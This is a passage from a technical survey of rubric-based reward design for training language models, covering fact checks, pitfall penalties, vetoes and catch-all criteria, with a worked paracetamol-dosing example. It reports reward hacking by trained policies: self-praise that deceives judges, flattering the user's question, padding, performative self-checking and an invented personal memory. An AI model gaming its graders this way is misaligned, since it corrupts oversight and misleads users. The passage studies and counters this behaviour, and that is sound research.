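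Baichuan's system is particularly weak at checking doses. Each training step can produce thousands of claims, so the system stores its verdicts and reuses them for claims with the same or a similar meaning. By late in training, about 80% of claims had a stored verdict, and the number of searches had fallen by roughly 85%. Baichuan acknowledges in its technical report that the system may treat two claims as equivalent when they differ only slightly in dosage. The system could then mark a false dose as supported because it had stored that verdict for a similar dose. According to the report, grouping and weighting the claims deals with this problem, but the grouping also relies on similar meaning, so it could merge the same two claims.

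Some sound advice has no published source. Baichuan's training penalty treats uncertain claims the same as refuted ones, so a correct judgment that physicians learn from practice can be penalized as heavily as a fabricated claim. MetaRubric's judge may accept such a judgment based on its own knowledge, but this also makes it easier for a plausible fabrication to pass.

### True statements that still do harm

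The sentence "Adults can take up to 1,200 milligrams of ibuprofen a day without a prescription" is true, but it is dangerous in an answer to a woman in late pregnancy. A verifier that receives it as an atomic claim has no information about who asked. A recommendation for a needless scan might not count as a factual claim.

*G-CARL* (2026), a method for training models that explain medical reports to patients, deals with part of this problem. A verifier receives each claim with the patient's question and report, and checks whether the claim is relevant and whether the evidence supports it. A claim is relevant if it is based on the report, directly addresses the question or gives context that the case needs. The relevance check should filter out padding that is factually correct, such as a paragraph on the history of paracetamol. The sentence about ibuprofen could still pass, because it is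 about painkillers and has good sources.

### The cost of checking, and the incentive to say less

Han and colleagues spend between $0.50 and $1.00 to evaluate one report. That is affordable for a benchmark, but a training run with five passes over 12,500 questions and 16 responses to each produces a million responses. Verifying 47 claims in each response at their price of $0.95 per 1,000 claims would cost about $45,000, not including extracting the claims or searching for sources. Baichuan's stored verdicts and MetaRubric's single judge call avoid most of this expense but are somewhat less reliable.

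A policy can still avoid false claims by making fewer claims. To prevent this, Baichuan withholds the penalty until the rubric score is high. *G-CARL* instead rewards the harmonic mean of the share of claims that are valid and the response's coverage. A response with only valid claims but one-third coverage gets 0.5, while one with full coverage and 60% valid claims gets 0.75. The harmonic mean stays low when either quantity is low, so neither saying little nor padding earns a high reward.

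Any such measure needs a standard for what the answer should have covered, and in Baichuan-M3 and MetaRubric that standard is mostly the rubric. An answer that makes fewer claims loses points if it omits content the criteria require. Useful advice that no criterion covers usually earns no points, and each extra claim could fail the fact check, so training gives the policy little incentive to include it.

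## Writing penalties for foreseeable faults into the rubric

A fact check needs a source for every claim, and it can pass a true sentence that is dangerous for the person asking. It takes less work to predict a fault and penalize it in the rubric. A *pitfall criterion* describes one specific fault that the rubric's author expects, and has a negative weight. In the painkiller example, the physician could add the pitfall criterion "gives a maximum daily dose of paracetamol above 4 grams". The judge then needs no search and little medical knowledge, because the criterion includes the limit.

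The penalty also has to be large enough. Response B earned two points more than Response A by covering the warning symptoms, so a penalty of less than two points leaves B ahead. Mahmoud and colleagues' training formula gives these rewards:

| Penalty for the false dose | Response A (accurate, incomplete) | Response B (complete, false dose) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 point | 0.82 | 0.91 |
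| 2 points | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 points | 0.87 | 0.67 |

Some expert-written rubrics allow much larger penalties. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of difficult professional questions, experts can deduct 8 to 10 points for an error that makes a response invalid, harmful or unethical.

### Pitfalls written from a model answer

Gunjal and colleagues made pitfalls a standard part of their training rubrics, which language models wrote. GPT-4o received about 20,000 medical questions, each with a reference answer, and o3-mini received a similar number of science questions. The instructions asked for 7 to 20 criteria per question in four categories. For training, the researchers replaced the models' weights with one fixed value per category:

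| Category | What it covers | Weight in the rubric | Value in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | Facts and safety checks that a valid answer needs | 5 | 1.0 |
| Important | Key reasoning, completeness, clarity | 3 to 4 | 0.7 |
| Optional | Helpful style or extra depth | 1 to 2 | 0.3 |
| Pitfall | Common mistakes and omissions | −1 or −2 | 0.9 |

A pitfall about the paracetamol dose couldn't put Response A ahead of B with the original weights, but it could with the training values. If the three painkiller criteria count as essential, important and optional, A scores 0.90 and B 0.69. The medical rubrics contain about one pitfall per question, and pitfalls account for roughly 16% of the total training value.

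The researchers tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. *Explicit aggregation* takes the weighted sum of separate verdicts. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the response with the whole list of criteria and gives one mark from 1 to 10, so the judge decides how much a pitfall matters. It might even mark B down for an overdose that no criterion mentions, although it is instructed to base the mark on the rubric.

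Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. The best policies achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, over policies trained on a judge's overall mark without a rubric. The HealthBench gain is less certain because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation, and Mahmoud and colleagues later found that policies learn to exploit that model's errors. The GPQA-Diamond gain doesn't have this problem because the questions have known answers.

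### Removing the pitfalls changed nothing

Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench conversations with parts of the rubrics removed, and tested them on 1,000 others. The policy trained without the pitfall criteria scored 37.2%, the same as the policy trained with all criteria.

They suggest that the pitfalls were poor because predicting a model's most common or serious mistakes often takes human intuition and expertise. The way the rubrics were written supports this. The model that wrote them had a reference answer and could turn its facts into positive criteria. But a good answer doesn't show which mistakes to penalize, so the model had to predict them.

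Physician-written rubrics did no better than machine-written ones. A policy trained on HealthBench's own physician-written rubrics, which include negative criteria, scored 34.8%, while one trained on machine-written rubrics scored 35.9%. However, the researchers didn't train a policy on the physicians' rubrics without the negative criteria, so these results don't show whether the expert-written penalties helped.

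The test could also easily have missed a one-point improvement from the pitfalls. Both comparisons appear to include the same setup, with o3-mini writing the rubrics from reference answers, but it scored 35.9% in one and 37.2% in the other. Removing the category labels raised the score to 38.8%, and the researchers describe that difference as minimal too.

HealthBench is also poorly suited to this question, because it mostly rewards what a response includes. A policy could have stopped making the mistakes named in the pitfalls without gaining many points. To find out whether it did, someone would have to count those mistakes in both policies' responses.

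### Criteria that a bad answer meets

A verdict of "met" on a pitfall can mean that the response commits the fault or that it avoids it, depending on the wording, so the sign of the weight has to match the wording. In Gunjal and colleagues' paper, the two don't always match. According to a footnote, pitfalls have a positive value in training because they are worded positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation". But the instructions for writing medical rubrics require every pitfall to start with "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and to have a negative weight.

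The paper prints two rubrics in full, and they contain one pitfall of each type, both with a weight of −1. The medical pitfall applies when the response "does not mention" the risks of correcting acidosis too quickly, so a bad answer meets it. The science pitfall says the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something about solubility constants, so a good answer meets it. Scoring both with a negative weight takes a point from the good science answer, while scoring both with a positive weight gives a point to the bad medical answer.

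The researchers may have reworded the pitfalls before training, and a judge may guess the intention from the label "Pitfall". But if some pitfalls rewarded the faults they were meant to penalize, that could also explain why removing them made no difference.

Physicians make such mistakes too. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) describes how Japanese clinicians reviewed a translation of HealthBench. In one conversation, a user demands a yes or no on whether an unknown herbal mix definitely cures migraines. The original rubric gives 10 points if the response "incorrectly states" that the mix can't. That statement is correct, so a judge that follows the wording could deny a good answer the points. The reviewers changed "incorrectly" to "correctly". For another criterion, they kept the text and corrected the sign of the points.

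Penalties can also be too broad. In a conversation about breastfeeding, a criterion worth −9 points contradicted another worth +5, until a reviewer limited the penalty to responses that recommend too much caffeine. These individual cases don't show how common such errors are among HealthBench's thousands of criteria.

Even when the sign is right, the judge has to keep in mind that "met" means the response has the fault. Li and colleagues give their judge an example in which an assistant correctly says that smoking is harmful. The criterion is "fails to give the user accurate information", so the judge must answer "not met". *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, explains the same rule to its judge in three paragraphs and then states for each criterion whether it is negative.

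*V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for training models that answer questions about images, prevents the problem by wording every pitfall as something to avoid, so "met" is always good. The choice of wording affects training only if the judge misreads one of the two versions.

### Policies that praise their own answers

Two teams at technology companies wrote penalties after seeing what their policies did. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, deals with following complicated instructions. Experts wrote the prompts and rubrics for its benchmark of 1,645 conversations. Typical criteria are that a response recommends five to eight hikes, or that every hiking time has the right format. But for training, a language model trained on thousands of expert rubrics wrote the criteria.

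Early in the experiments, the policy began adding sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the judge sometimes accepted these claims as true. This was partly judge error, since a perfect judge would have ignored them. But the rubrics also had no criterion against a response evaluating itself, so the policy could add any amount of this text without losing points.

The team trained the judge to agree more closely with human experts, raising its F1 from 0.515 to 0.728, and added two criteria to every rubric. The first requires the response to be clean, without "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and the second requires it to be complete, with no cut-off last sentence. A policy that keeps rewriting its answer until it reaches the length limit fails the second criterion.

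He et al. report that the two criteria solved the problem, but their evidence is a pair of sample responses to a teacher who wants five jokes about numbers. The policy trained with the extra criteria gives five jokes and stops, while the one trained without them follows most jokes with a note on the requirements the joke meets, then revises one joke and repeats the whole set several times. They don't report how often either policy did this. The trained policy's benchmark score rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, but that gain came from the whole method, including the new judge.

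Neither criterion would catch ordinary padding. The 900-word medical answers from Mahmoud and colleagues' policy would pass both if they contained no self-evaluation and ended with a complete sentence.

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), from Ant Group and Zhejiang University, reports similar behavior in a model trained for creative and emotional writing. The team first ran training without any protection. They then collected the responses with unusually high rewards, looked for recurring tricks, and wrote a check against two of them. The two tricks are praising the user's question in the opening sentence and praising the response itself. The check flags "This is a great question" but not "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field", because the second praises the field rather than the question.

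Any response with either feature gets a reward of zero, whatever its other merits. Huang and colleagues report that the check prevented sudden jumps in reward that had made further training useless, and allowed longer runs. They give no figures comparing runs with and without it. The finished model scored 5.2 points higher than its base model on average across seven benchmarks, but the paper doesn't show how much of this gain came from the check.

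One of the researchers' own samples shows what the check for praise would miss. When a user asks when it has felt most alive, the trained model describes the third day of a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, while the base model replies that it has no personal experiences. The rubric for this style rewards an authentic voice and concrete physical details, and the researchers present the response as a success. It may be one for a writing assistant, but a user who asked sincerely would receive an invented memory.

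*Rubric Dropout* counts the work of writing such penalties as a drawback. This drawback is minor for two sentences that a team can reuse for every prompt, but more serious for pitfalls that an expert must write separately for thousands of questions.

### Canceling the whole reward

Under the rule Huang and colleagues call a *veto*, failing one critical criterion cancels the points from all the others. In the painkiller example, a veto on the false dose gives Response B zero and leaves Response A at 0.8. Nobody has to work out how large the penalty should be, and the policy can't make up the lost points by adding other content. *V-Rubrics* uses the same rule for pitfalls.

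He and colleagues go further by giving a response a reward of 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. Failing any one criterion, including either of the two against reward hacking, therefore loses the whole reward. This method scored 58.1% on the benchmark, compared with 53.6% for rewarding the share of criteria met. They also report 55.7% for a mixture of the two rewards, but its three category scores average only 52.8%. The benchmark counts only responses that meet every criterion, which favors the all-or-nothing reward.

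The same rule would work less well for the painkiller question. Response A leaves out the warning symptoms, so it would get zero, like the response with the overdose. If a group contained only A and B, the policy would learn nothing from it.

Vetoes also make judge errors more damaging. If a rubric has ten vetoes and the judge wrongly reports each fault in 5% of clean responses, about 40% of clean responses get zero, assuming the errors are independent. Vetoes are therefore safest when limited to a few faults that a judge can recognize reliably, such as praise in the first sentence. Subtle medical errors do more harm but are much harder to recognize.

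*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* limits each veto to one part of the rubric. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups and writes a *failure clause* for each, describing a fault such as delaying urgent care. A response that triggers a clause loses that group's points but keeps the rest. This is the rewritten rubric that penalized the needless risky test before any training.

The effect after training was smaller. The smaller policy scored 36.8 on the physicians' consensus criteria with failure clauses and 34.5 without them. The standard deviation across three seeds was 2.7 with the clauses and 1.1 without, so the gain could be noise. The clauses didn't stop padding. Responses averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training, because added material still earned reward in each group.

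### How many faults a short list can catch

A penalty protects only against a fault that someone has seen or imagined. The paracetamol pitfall catches the threefold overdose, but it does nothing if the policy invents a dose of codeine instead. *PRBench* includes a tax law criterion that penalizes a response for discussing Section 355 of the US tax code when that section is irrelevant. An expert can list the sections a good answer needs but can't list every irrelevant one, so a response could discuss other irrelevant sections without losing a point.

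An incomplete list can still be useful. If a few faults cause most of the damage, a modest number of penalties could prevent much of it. Suppose there are 1,000 possible faults, and each one's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common occurs a tenth as often as the first. The top 50 then make up 60% of all occurrences. If frequency falls only with the square root of rank, the top 50 make up 21%.

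Faults of form seem to recur. The teams at Meta and Ant Group used different base models and tasks, yet both found policies that praised their own responses. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a related fault in mathematics. Xie, Zhao and colleagues trained a policy with the rubric method of Gunjal and colleagues and tested it on a mathematics competition. In 48.1% of its solutions, the policy repeatedly rewrote and rechecked its steps, which earned points for visible effort. A criterion against repetitive self-checking might have helped in both mathematics and instruction following.

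There is less evidence that substantive errors recur. Xie and colleagues had GPT-5 solve each of about 16,000 problems several times and compared its final answers with the known solutions. GPT-5 then compared the correct and flawed attempts and wrote criteria, including pitfalls, based on the differences. The pitfalls could therefore come from mistakes a model had actually made. On six mathematics benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with their full method scored 3.57 points higher on average than one trained with Gunjal and colleagues' method, and a 32-billion-parameter policy scored 2.75 points higher.

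The pitfalls may not explain the gain, because the method also scored each step of a solution separately and kept the reward for correct final answers apart from the rubric score. Pitfalls drawn from GPT-5's mistakes can help a Qwen policy only if the two models make some of the same errors, and the overall gain doesn't show that they do. Medical advice rarely has an answer key to separate good attempts from flawed ones, so a physician would have to read the responses to find the mistakes.

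How often a fault recurs also depends on how narrowly the criterion describes it. A model may invent doses in answers about hundreds of drugs, but a criterion with a 4-gram limit applies only to paracetamol. The physician could instead write "gives an incorrect dose of any drug" and use it for every question, but that criterion would not give the judge the correct doses.

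## General requirements added to every rubric

A criterion against wrong doses of any drug would still miss a false claim about how paracetamol works, or advice to wait out a dangerous symptom. The broadest option is a *catch-all criterion*, a general requirement that the trainer adds to every rubric to cover faults nobody listed. For the painkiller question, it could read "contains no false or unsafe statement". This wording gives the judge no figure to compare with the answer, unlike the pitfall with its limit of 4 grams. It also usually comes without the search for evidence used in claim-by-claim checking, so its value depends on how often the judge notices the fault unaided.

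### How often the judge has to notice

Suppose a response earns the catch-all's weight, $w$, when the judge finds nothing false or unsafe in it. The judge flags the threefold overdose in Response B with probability $p$ and wrongly flags the accurate Response A with probability $q$. A had 8 points before and B had 10, so their average totals are now

$$A:\; 8 + w(1-q) \qquad\qquad B:\; 10 + w(1-p)$$

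Both are out of $10 + w$, so A scores higher on average only if $w(p-q) > 2$. If the judge catches the overdose half the time and wrongly flags A one time in ten, $w$ must exceed 5, the weight of the advice on ibuprofen. The table keeps $q$ at 0.1:

| Chance that the judge flags B | $w$ must exceed | Catch-all's share of the rubric at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 33% |
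| 0.3 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 67% |
| 0.1 | no weight is enough | – |

A judge that flags errors readily doesn't solve the problem. If it flags B 90% of the time but also flags A 60% of the time, the weight must be above 6.7.

The condition on $w$ compares average scores, but in a GRPO group of just A and B, only the order of their scores matters. With any weight above 2, A scores higher only when the judge flags B and passes A, which happens with probability $p(1-q)$, or 45% of the time in the first example. B scores higher the other 55% of the time, so training favors the overdose on balance even if $w$ is 100. In a large group with many responses of each kind, a single verdict barely changes the mean or the standard deviation, so the condition is a good guide to which kind of response training favors.

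Running the judge several times and averaging its verdicts also helps if its misses are random. Averaging doesn't help when the judge lacks the information needed to catch an error, such as a drug's maximum dose, because it will miss that error every time.

Training can also lower $p$. Suppose the judge always recognizes half of the policy's typical false statements and never recognizes the other half, so $p$ starts at 0.5. The policy learns to avoid the statements that are penalized, leaving only those the judge can't recognize, and increasing the weight won't add a penalty for them.

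### A universal requirement against padding

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), based on work at Apple, uses a catch-all requirement in a system that trains language models to follow instructions. Language models wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 requests that users had sent to chatbots. Each item is a yes/no question with an importance weight from 0 to 100.

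The researchers had four small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, answer each request. A 72-billion-parameter model then read these answers and listed their possible failures as checklist items. Unlike the physician in the painkiller example, this model had bad answers to work from when it wrote the criteria.

It is unclear whether basing the checklists on sample answers made them more complete. When the researchers rated checklists for 50 requests, those based on sample answers scored 82 for comprehensiveness, and those based on the request alone scored 74. When GPT-4o rated checklists for 500 requests, the order reversed, with scores of 65 and 69 respectively. The paper describes the trends in the two evaluations as consistent, but they conflict on comprehensiveness, the measure closest to coverage. The checklists based on sample answers were rated better overall in both evaluations.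 The policy trained with them also did better on two of three benchmarks and nearly the same on the third.

In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. If someone asks for a wedding speech, for example, a description of a good speech could satisfy an item such as "Does the text mention how the couple met?" The researchers therefore added a *universal requirement* to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. It asks whether the response addresses the request directly, "without excessive or off-topic information", and whether its tone suits the context. They took the idea partly from SALMON, a 2023 training method whose developers added three fixed instructions to address a similar problem.

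This requirement covers padding, evasion and tone, not truth or safety. Response B would probably pass it, because giving a maximum dose is relevant to the question and the tone may be fine.

Even at the maximum weight, the universal requirement may not determine which response scores higher. One checklist in the paper, on how a coordination disorder affects command in the fire service, has five items with weights of 100, 90, 80, 75 and 75. A universal requirement with a weight of 100 would make up 19% of the new total. In the painkiller rubric, the requirement would have a maximum weight of 5. If the judge caught the overdose half the time and wrongly flagged A one time in ten, that weight would only make A and B tie on average.

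The table compares the original 7-billion-parameter policy with two trained versions. The same 72-billion-parameter judge scored the training responses for both, giving a single overall mark for one version and using the checklists for the other. The first three benchmarks test how well models follow detailed instructions, and the last two compare answers to more general requests.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on an overall mark | Trained on checklists |
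|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

Checklist training was the only method in the paper that improved all five benchmarks. But the researchers didn't train a policy without the universal requirement, so its contribution is unknown. Removing it wouldn't have fully isolated its effect, because the judge's instructions for scoring every item also mention off-topic information and tone.

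The benchmark results don't show whether the requirement prevented padding. Correcting for length shrinks the gain on AlpacaEval from 2.7 points to 0.9, which suggests that longer answers produced part of it. On Arena-Hard, correcting for style increases the gain from 3.3 points to 5.6.

The policy also had less opportunity to exploit the checklist than under GRPO. The researchers sampled two responses to each request before training, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on some checklist item, and trained the policy to prefer the higher-scoring response. The policy received no rewards for new responses during training, so it couldn't keep finding weaknesses in the judge through trial and error.

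*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides the best test of a similar requirement under GRPO. It added a criterion on relevance and scope to its medical rubrics, and this recovered less than a third of the policy's loss on the physicians' consensus criteria.

### Seven guidelines that can cancel a criterion

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) attaches general requirements to each criterion instead of adding one more item to the rubric. The paper trains a model to write research plans. A language model extracted research goals and ten rubric items for each goal from published papers. One item, for example, requires that a proposed method run without human intervention. Although the rubrics were machine-written, machine learning experts rated 84% of the items they checked as at least necessary for a good plan.

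For each item, the grader looks at the relevant part of the plan and lists any of seven guidelines that it violates. The guidelines require that this part

- handles everything the item asks for
- gives specific details
- has no overlooked flaws
- justifies its choices
- avoids unnecessary cost and complexity
- raises no ethical problems
- is consistent with the rest of the plan.

Goel and colleagues based the general requirements on common failures of machine-generated research ideas and on existing rubric benchmarks. A single violation cancels the credit for a rubric item. The reward is the share of items with no violations, minus 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or has the wrong format. They needed the word limit because plans had become much longer in early experiments.

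In the painkiller example, suppose Response B gives the false dose in its passage on paracetamol. A grader that notices the error cancels the 3 points for naming paracetamol, which leaves B with 7 points to A's 8. But if B gives the dose in a closing paragraph on fever, which no criterion covers, the grader has no credit to cancel even if it notices the error. The guidelines make each criterion stricter, but they give little protection against errors in parts of a response that no criterion covers.

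To test the two parts of this reward, Goel and colleagues trained a smaller, 4-billion-parameter policy with each part removed. Claude 4 Sonnet then graded the plans:

| Training reward | Items satisfied |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 12.0% |
| General guidelines only | 20.9% |
| Specific items only | 19.8% |
| Both | 29.7% |

Claude applied the guidelines when it graded, so a policy trained without them was at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore had language models compare pairs of plans using the questions they had written for human experts. The models preferred the policy trained on both items and guidelines to the one trained on items alone in 69.1% of comparisons, and to the one trained on guidelines alone in 63.4%. The advantage may partly reflect longer training, since the researchers used that policy's version from step 200 and the other two policies' versions from step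 100.

### What human experts preferred

The main evaluation compared a trained 30-billion-parameter model with the same model before training. Twenty-five machine learning experts judged plans for 100 research goals, with three experts for each goal. They chose between the plans before seeing the rubric items.

| Question | Trained policy preferred |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
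| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without unnecessary complexity | 36.4% |

This is the opposite of what Mahmoud and colleagues found in medicine, where judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. The guidelines may be one reason, but this system also had a strict word limit and a different kind of task. Goel and colleagues also stopped this run at step 100. By about step 120, the grader's scores were still rising, but those of Claude, the stronger judge, were not. The study can't separate these explanations.

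The trained policy did worst on feasibility, although one of the seven guidelines explicitly penalizes unnecessary complexity. During training, the grader's scores for cost and effort efficiency rose while Claude's fell. The smaller policy trained with the guidelines was also weak on feasibility, winning only 28.6% of comparisons judged by language models against the one trained without the guidelines.

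One likely cause is that the grader was a frozen copy of the untrained policy, so it may have been just as poor at judging when a plan was too complicated. Each of the ten items also rewarded additional content, which made the plans more complex. A general requirement for simplicity couldn't offset this effect when the grader missed violations.

### Judges agree less on general requirements

Goel and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how closely pairs of stronger judges agreed on each guideline. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table gives the range across three pairs of judges and three fields of research.

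| Guideline | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Handles everything the item asks for | 0.57–0.63 |
| Specific details | 0.33–0.45 |
| No overlooked flaws | 0.20–0.34 |
| Justified choices | 0.20–0.35 |
| Consistent with the rest of the plan | 0.23–0.29 |
| No unnecessary cost or complexity | 0.17–0.25 |
| No ethical problems | 0.18–0.25 |

Only the first guideline depends mainly on the item's own wording, and judges agree on it far more than on the others. "No overlooked flaws" comes closest to covering all unlisted errors, but judges agree poorly on it. The low kappa for ethics is less worrying than it looks, because nearly all plans pass. Judges give the same verdict about 90% of the time or more, but most of that agreement could occur by chance, which lowers kappa.

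Two judges can agree and both be wrong, so measuring their accuracy requires comparing them with experts. When experts considered an item violated, the judges also rejected it 89% to 98% of the time. When experts considered it satisfied, the judges still rejected it 51% to 78% of the time. In the painkiller example's terms, $p$ and $q$ are both high and differ by only 0.2 to 0.4, so the catch-all would need a weight of more than 5 to 10, depending on the judge, to put Response A ahead.

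These rates are for whole items, which combine the specific requirement with the guidelines, so they don't measure accuracy on the general requirements alone. The experts were also lenient and often accepted an item that a plan addressed imperfectly, so some of the judges' apparent false alarms may be real flaws.

Language model judges make mistakes even on narrow criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language models on RiceChem, a set of chemistry answers graded against specific rubric items. When the models judged one criterion at a time, they were correct 76% to 79% of the time. Judging the whole rubric at once changed their accuracy by about 2 percentage points at most, and none of the changes was clearly distinguishable from zero. The test gives a baseline for specific criteria but doesn't measure how much worse a judge does on a catch-all criterion.

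The medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues is a reason to expect worse, because the policy became less factually correct and the few general accuracy criteria in the rubrics did not detect the decline.

### An added weight or a gate

A catch-all whose weight is added to the score doesn't affect the points earned on other criteria, so a response can make up for a flagged error with more content. A *gate* removes points the response would otherwise have earned. It can apply to the whole response, like the vetoes described earlier, or to one criterion at a time, as in the research-plan system.

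For the painkiller answers, assume the judge wrongly flags Response A one time in ten. With the item-by-item gate, assume instead that it wrongly cancels each sound criterion one time in ten.

| Form of the catch-all | A scores higher on average if the judge flags the overdose more than |
|---|---|
| Added criterion with a weight of 5 | 50% of the time |
| Gate on the paracetamol criterion | 70% of the time |
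| Gate on the whole response | 28% of the time |

A gate on the whole response can work with a less reliable judge than the other options can, because B loses all 10 of its points if the judge flags it. But A also loses all its points if the judge wrongly flags it. The item-by-item gate needs the most reliable judge here, because only 3 of B's points depend on the passage with the error.

Item-by-item gates accumulate false alarms, as multiple vetoes do. If a grader checks each item against seven guidelines, and each check has an independent 5% false-alarm rate, the grader will cancel about 30% of sound items.

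When most responses fail a gate, the policy learns little about the other criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* derives this for criteria that earn points only as a group. If the criteria are met independently, the expected gain from making one more likely to be met is proportional to the probability that all the others in its group are met. If the policy passes a catch-all in the group only 20% of the time, the expected gain from improving any other criterion in that group is at most a fifth of what it would be without the catch-all.

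A test before training is consistent with this. The researchers deleted the key recommendation from the untrained model's answers. The reward fell by 0.9 points on a 100-point scale under the ordinary weighted sum and by 0.8 when criteria earned points only in groups. Both drops are smaller than the effect of a harmless paraphrase. Grouping may not have increased the drop because many groups had already failed before the deletion and had no points left to lose. With a failure clause added to each group, the reward fell by 2.2 points.

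### The return of the overall mark

A trainer can compensate for an unreliable judge by raising the weight of the catch-all, but the reward then depends more on one broad judgment. At a weight of 20, two-thirds of the painkiller score would depend on whether the judge found anything false or unsafe. The physician's three criteria would matter much less, and the trainer could learn little from the score about why one response beat another.

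Rubrics were meant to replace this kind of overall judgment. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, the policy trained on an overall mark scored below its starting point on all five benchmarks. One example suggests why. A user asks for a Spanish translation of a greeting, and the judge gives 100 points both to a perfect translation and to a string of fragments from several languages. When the judge instead answers the checklist's questions, the perfect translation gets 95.2 and the fragments get 0.0. The researchers chose this example, so it doesn't show how often the overall mark fails this badly.

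The research-plan system avoids part of this problem because the grader has to name the violated guideline and the item it applies to. Goel and colleagues could see from this record that the grader's judgments of cost efficiency differed from Claude's. A single verdict of "contains something false or unsafe" would have hidden that difference.

A catch-all against errors also rewards saying less. In the earlier example, where each claim had a 3% chance of being false, going from ten claims to twenty would lower the score by about one point on average if the judge were perfect and the catch-all had a weight of 5. That discourages both padding and useful advice that no criterion rewards.

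The pressure to avoid errors disappears once an answer contains one, because the criterion is either met or not met and a second false statement doesn't lower the score further. If the judge is likely to flag the answer anyway, the policy has no incentive to remove some of the errors unless it can remove all of them.

If the weight is high, a model can score better by saying almost nothing. At a weight of 20, a reply that only tells the woman to ask her doctor earns 20 points out of 30 if the judge finds nothing wrong. Response B earns 10 if the judge flags the overdose. Ranking B lower is reasonable when its error is a dangerous dose, but B would also earn 10 if its only error were the year paracetamol went on sale. The physician could give unsafe statements a high weight and harmless errors a low one, but the judge would then also have to tell the two apart.

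## Revising criteria while the model trains

A catch-all criterion leaves the judge to recognize every fault by itself. A trainer can instead watch for faults as the policy starts to produce them and write a specific criterion for each one. MetaRubric rewords and reweights criteria during training but can't add new requirements. Other systems add new criteria, which they find by having a language model compare several answers to the same question.

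### From a difference between two answers to a criterion

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric has one criterion, worth 9 points, for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers get full marks, although one adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an irrelevant remark about the solubility of calcium carbonate.

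Their method adds criteria to a human-written rubric each time the policy trains on a question:

1. The current policy writes eight answers, and a *control policy* writes eight more. The control is either the model as it was before training or the policy from one step earlier.
2. Another model, o3-mini, compares one answer from each policy, with the existing rubric in view. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and for signs that an answer is gaming the rubric, and turns them into criteria with positive weights.
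3. After eight such comparisons, a model merges the duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The judge scores the policy's answers on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

Suppose the current policy writes Response B, with the threefold overdose of paracetamol, and the control policy writes Response A. The comparing model finds that only B gives a maximum dose. If it identifies the figure as wrong, it can add the criterion "states no daily dose of paracetamol above 4 grams", and any weight above 2 will give A the higher score. The grader can then check later responses against this criterion without having to identify the error itself.

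If the comparing model doesn't recognize the error, it may treat the dose as a helpful detail and write the criterion "states the maximum daily dose of paracetamol". If that criterion has a weight of 2 and the judge accepts the false figure, the revision makes the rubric worse by increasing B's lead over A from 2 points to 4.

### How much a missing criterion can distort training

Rezaei and colleagues give a formal reason for adding criteria. They assume that the true quality of a response is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, some in the rubric and some missing from it. Let $g_U$ be the gradient, or direction of parameter change, that the true reward would produce, and $g_R$ the one that the rubric produces. Then

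$$\|g_U - g_R\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\cdot\;\|w_I\|_1$$

The square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters $\theta$. The last term is the total absolute weight of the missing criteria. The bound holds because the two rewards differ only by the missing criteria's contribution, which can't exceed that total when verdicts are 0 or 1. If the painkiller rubric lacks a dose criterion worth 5 points and a brevity criterion worth 2, the missing weight is 7. Adding the dose criterion reduces it to 2.

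This is only an upper limit. A missing criterion has no effect on training, whatever its weight, if the policy never commits the fault it penalizes. The argument also assumes that each new criterion belongs in the true list and has the right weight. A mistaken criterion worth 3 points adds 3 to the possible distortion, so the result supports adding good criteria but doesn't help identify them.

### Results against fixed human-written rubrics

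The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts and, separately, on 1,864 problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. People wrote all the original rubrics, with specialists writing those for science. The comparison includes the universal requirement from the Apple checklist work and a version in which o3-mini derives criteria from single answers instead of pairs.

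| Training criteria | General, rubric score | General, win rate | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Science, rubric score | Science, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 55.4 | 39.0 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 33.6 | 31.9 |
| Human-written only | 61.0 | 62.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 39.2 | 51.8 |
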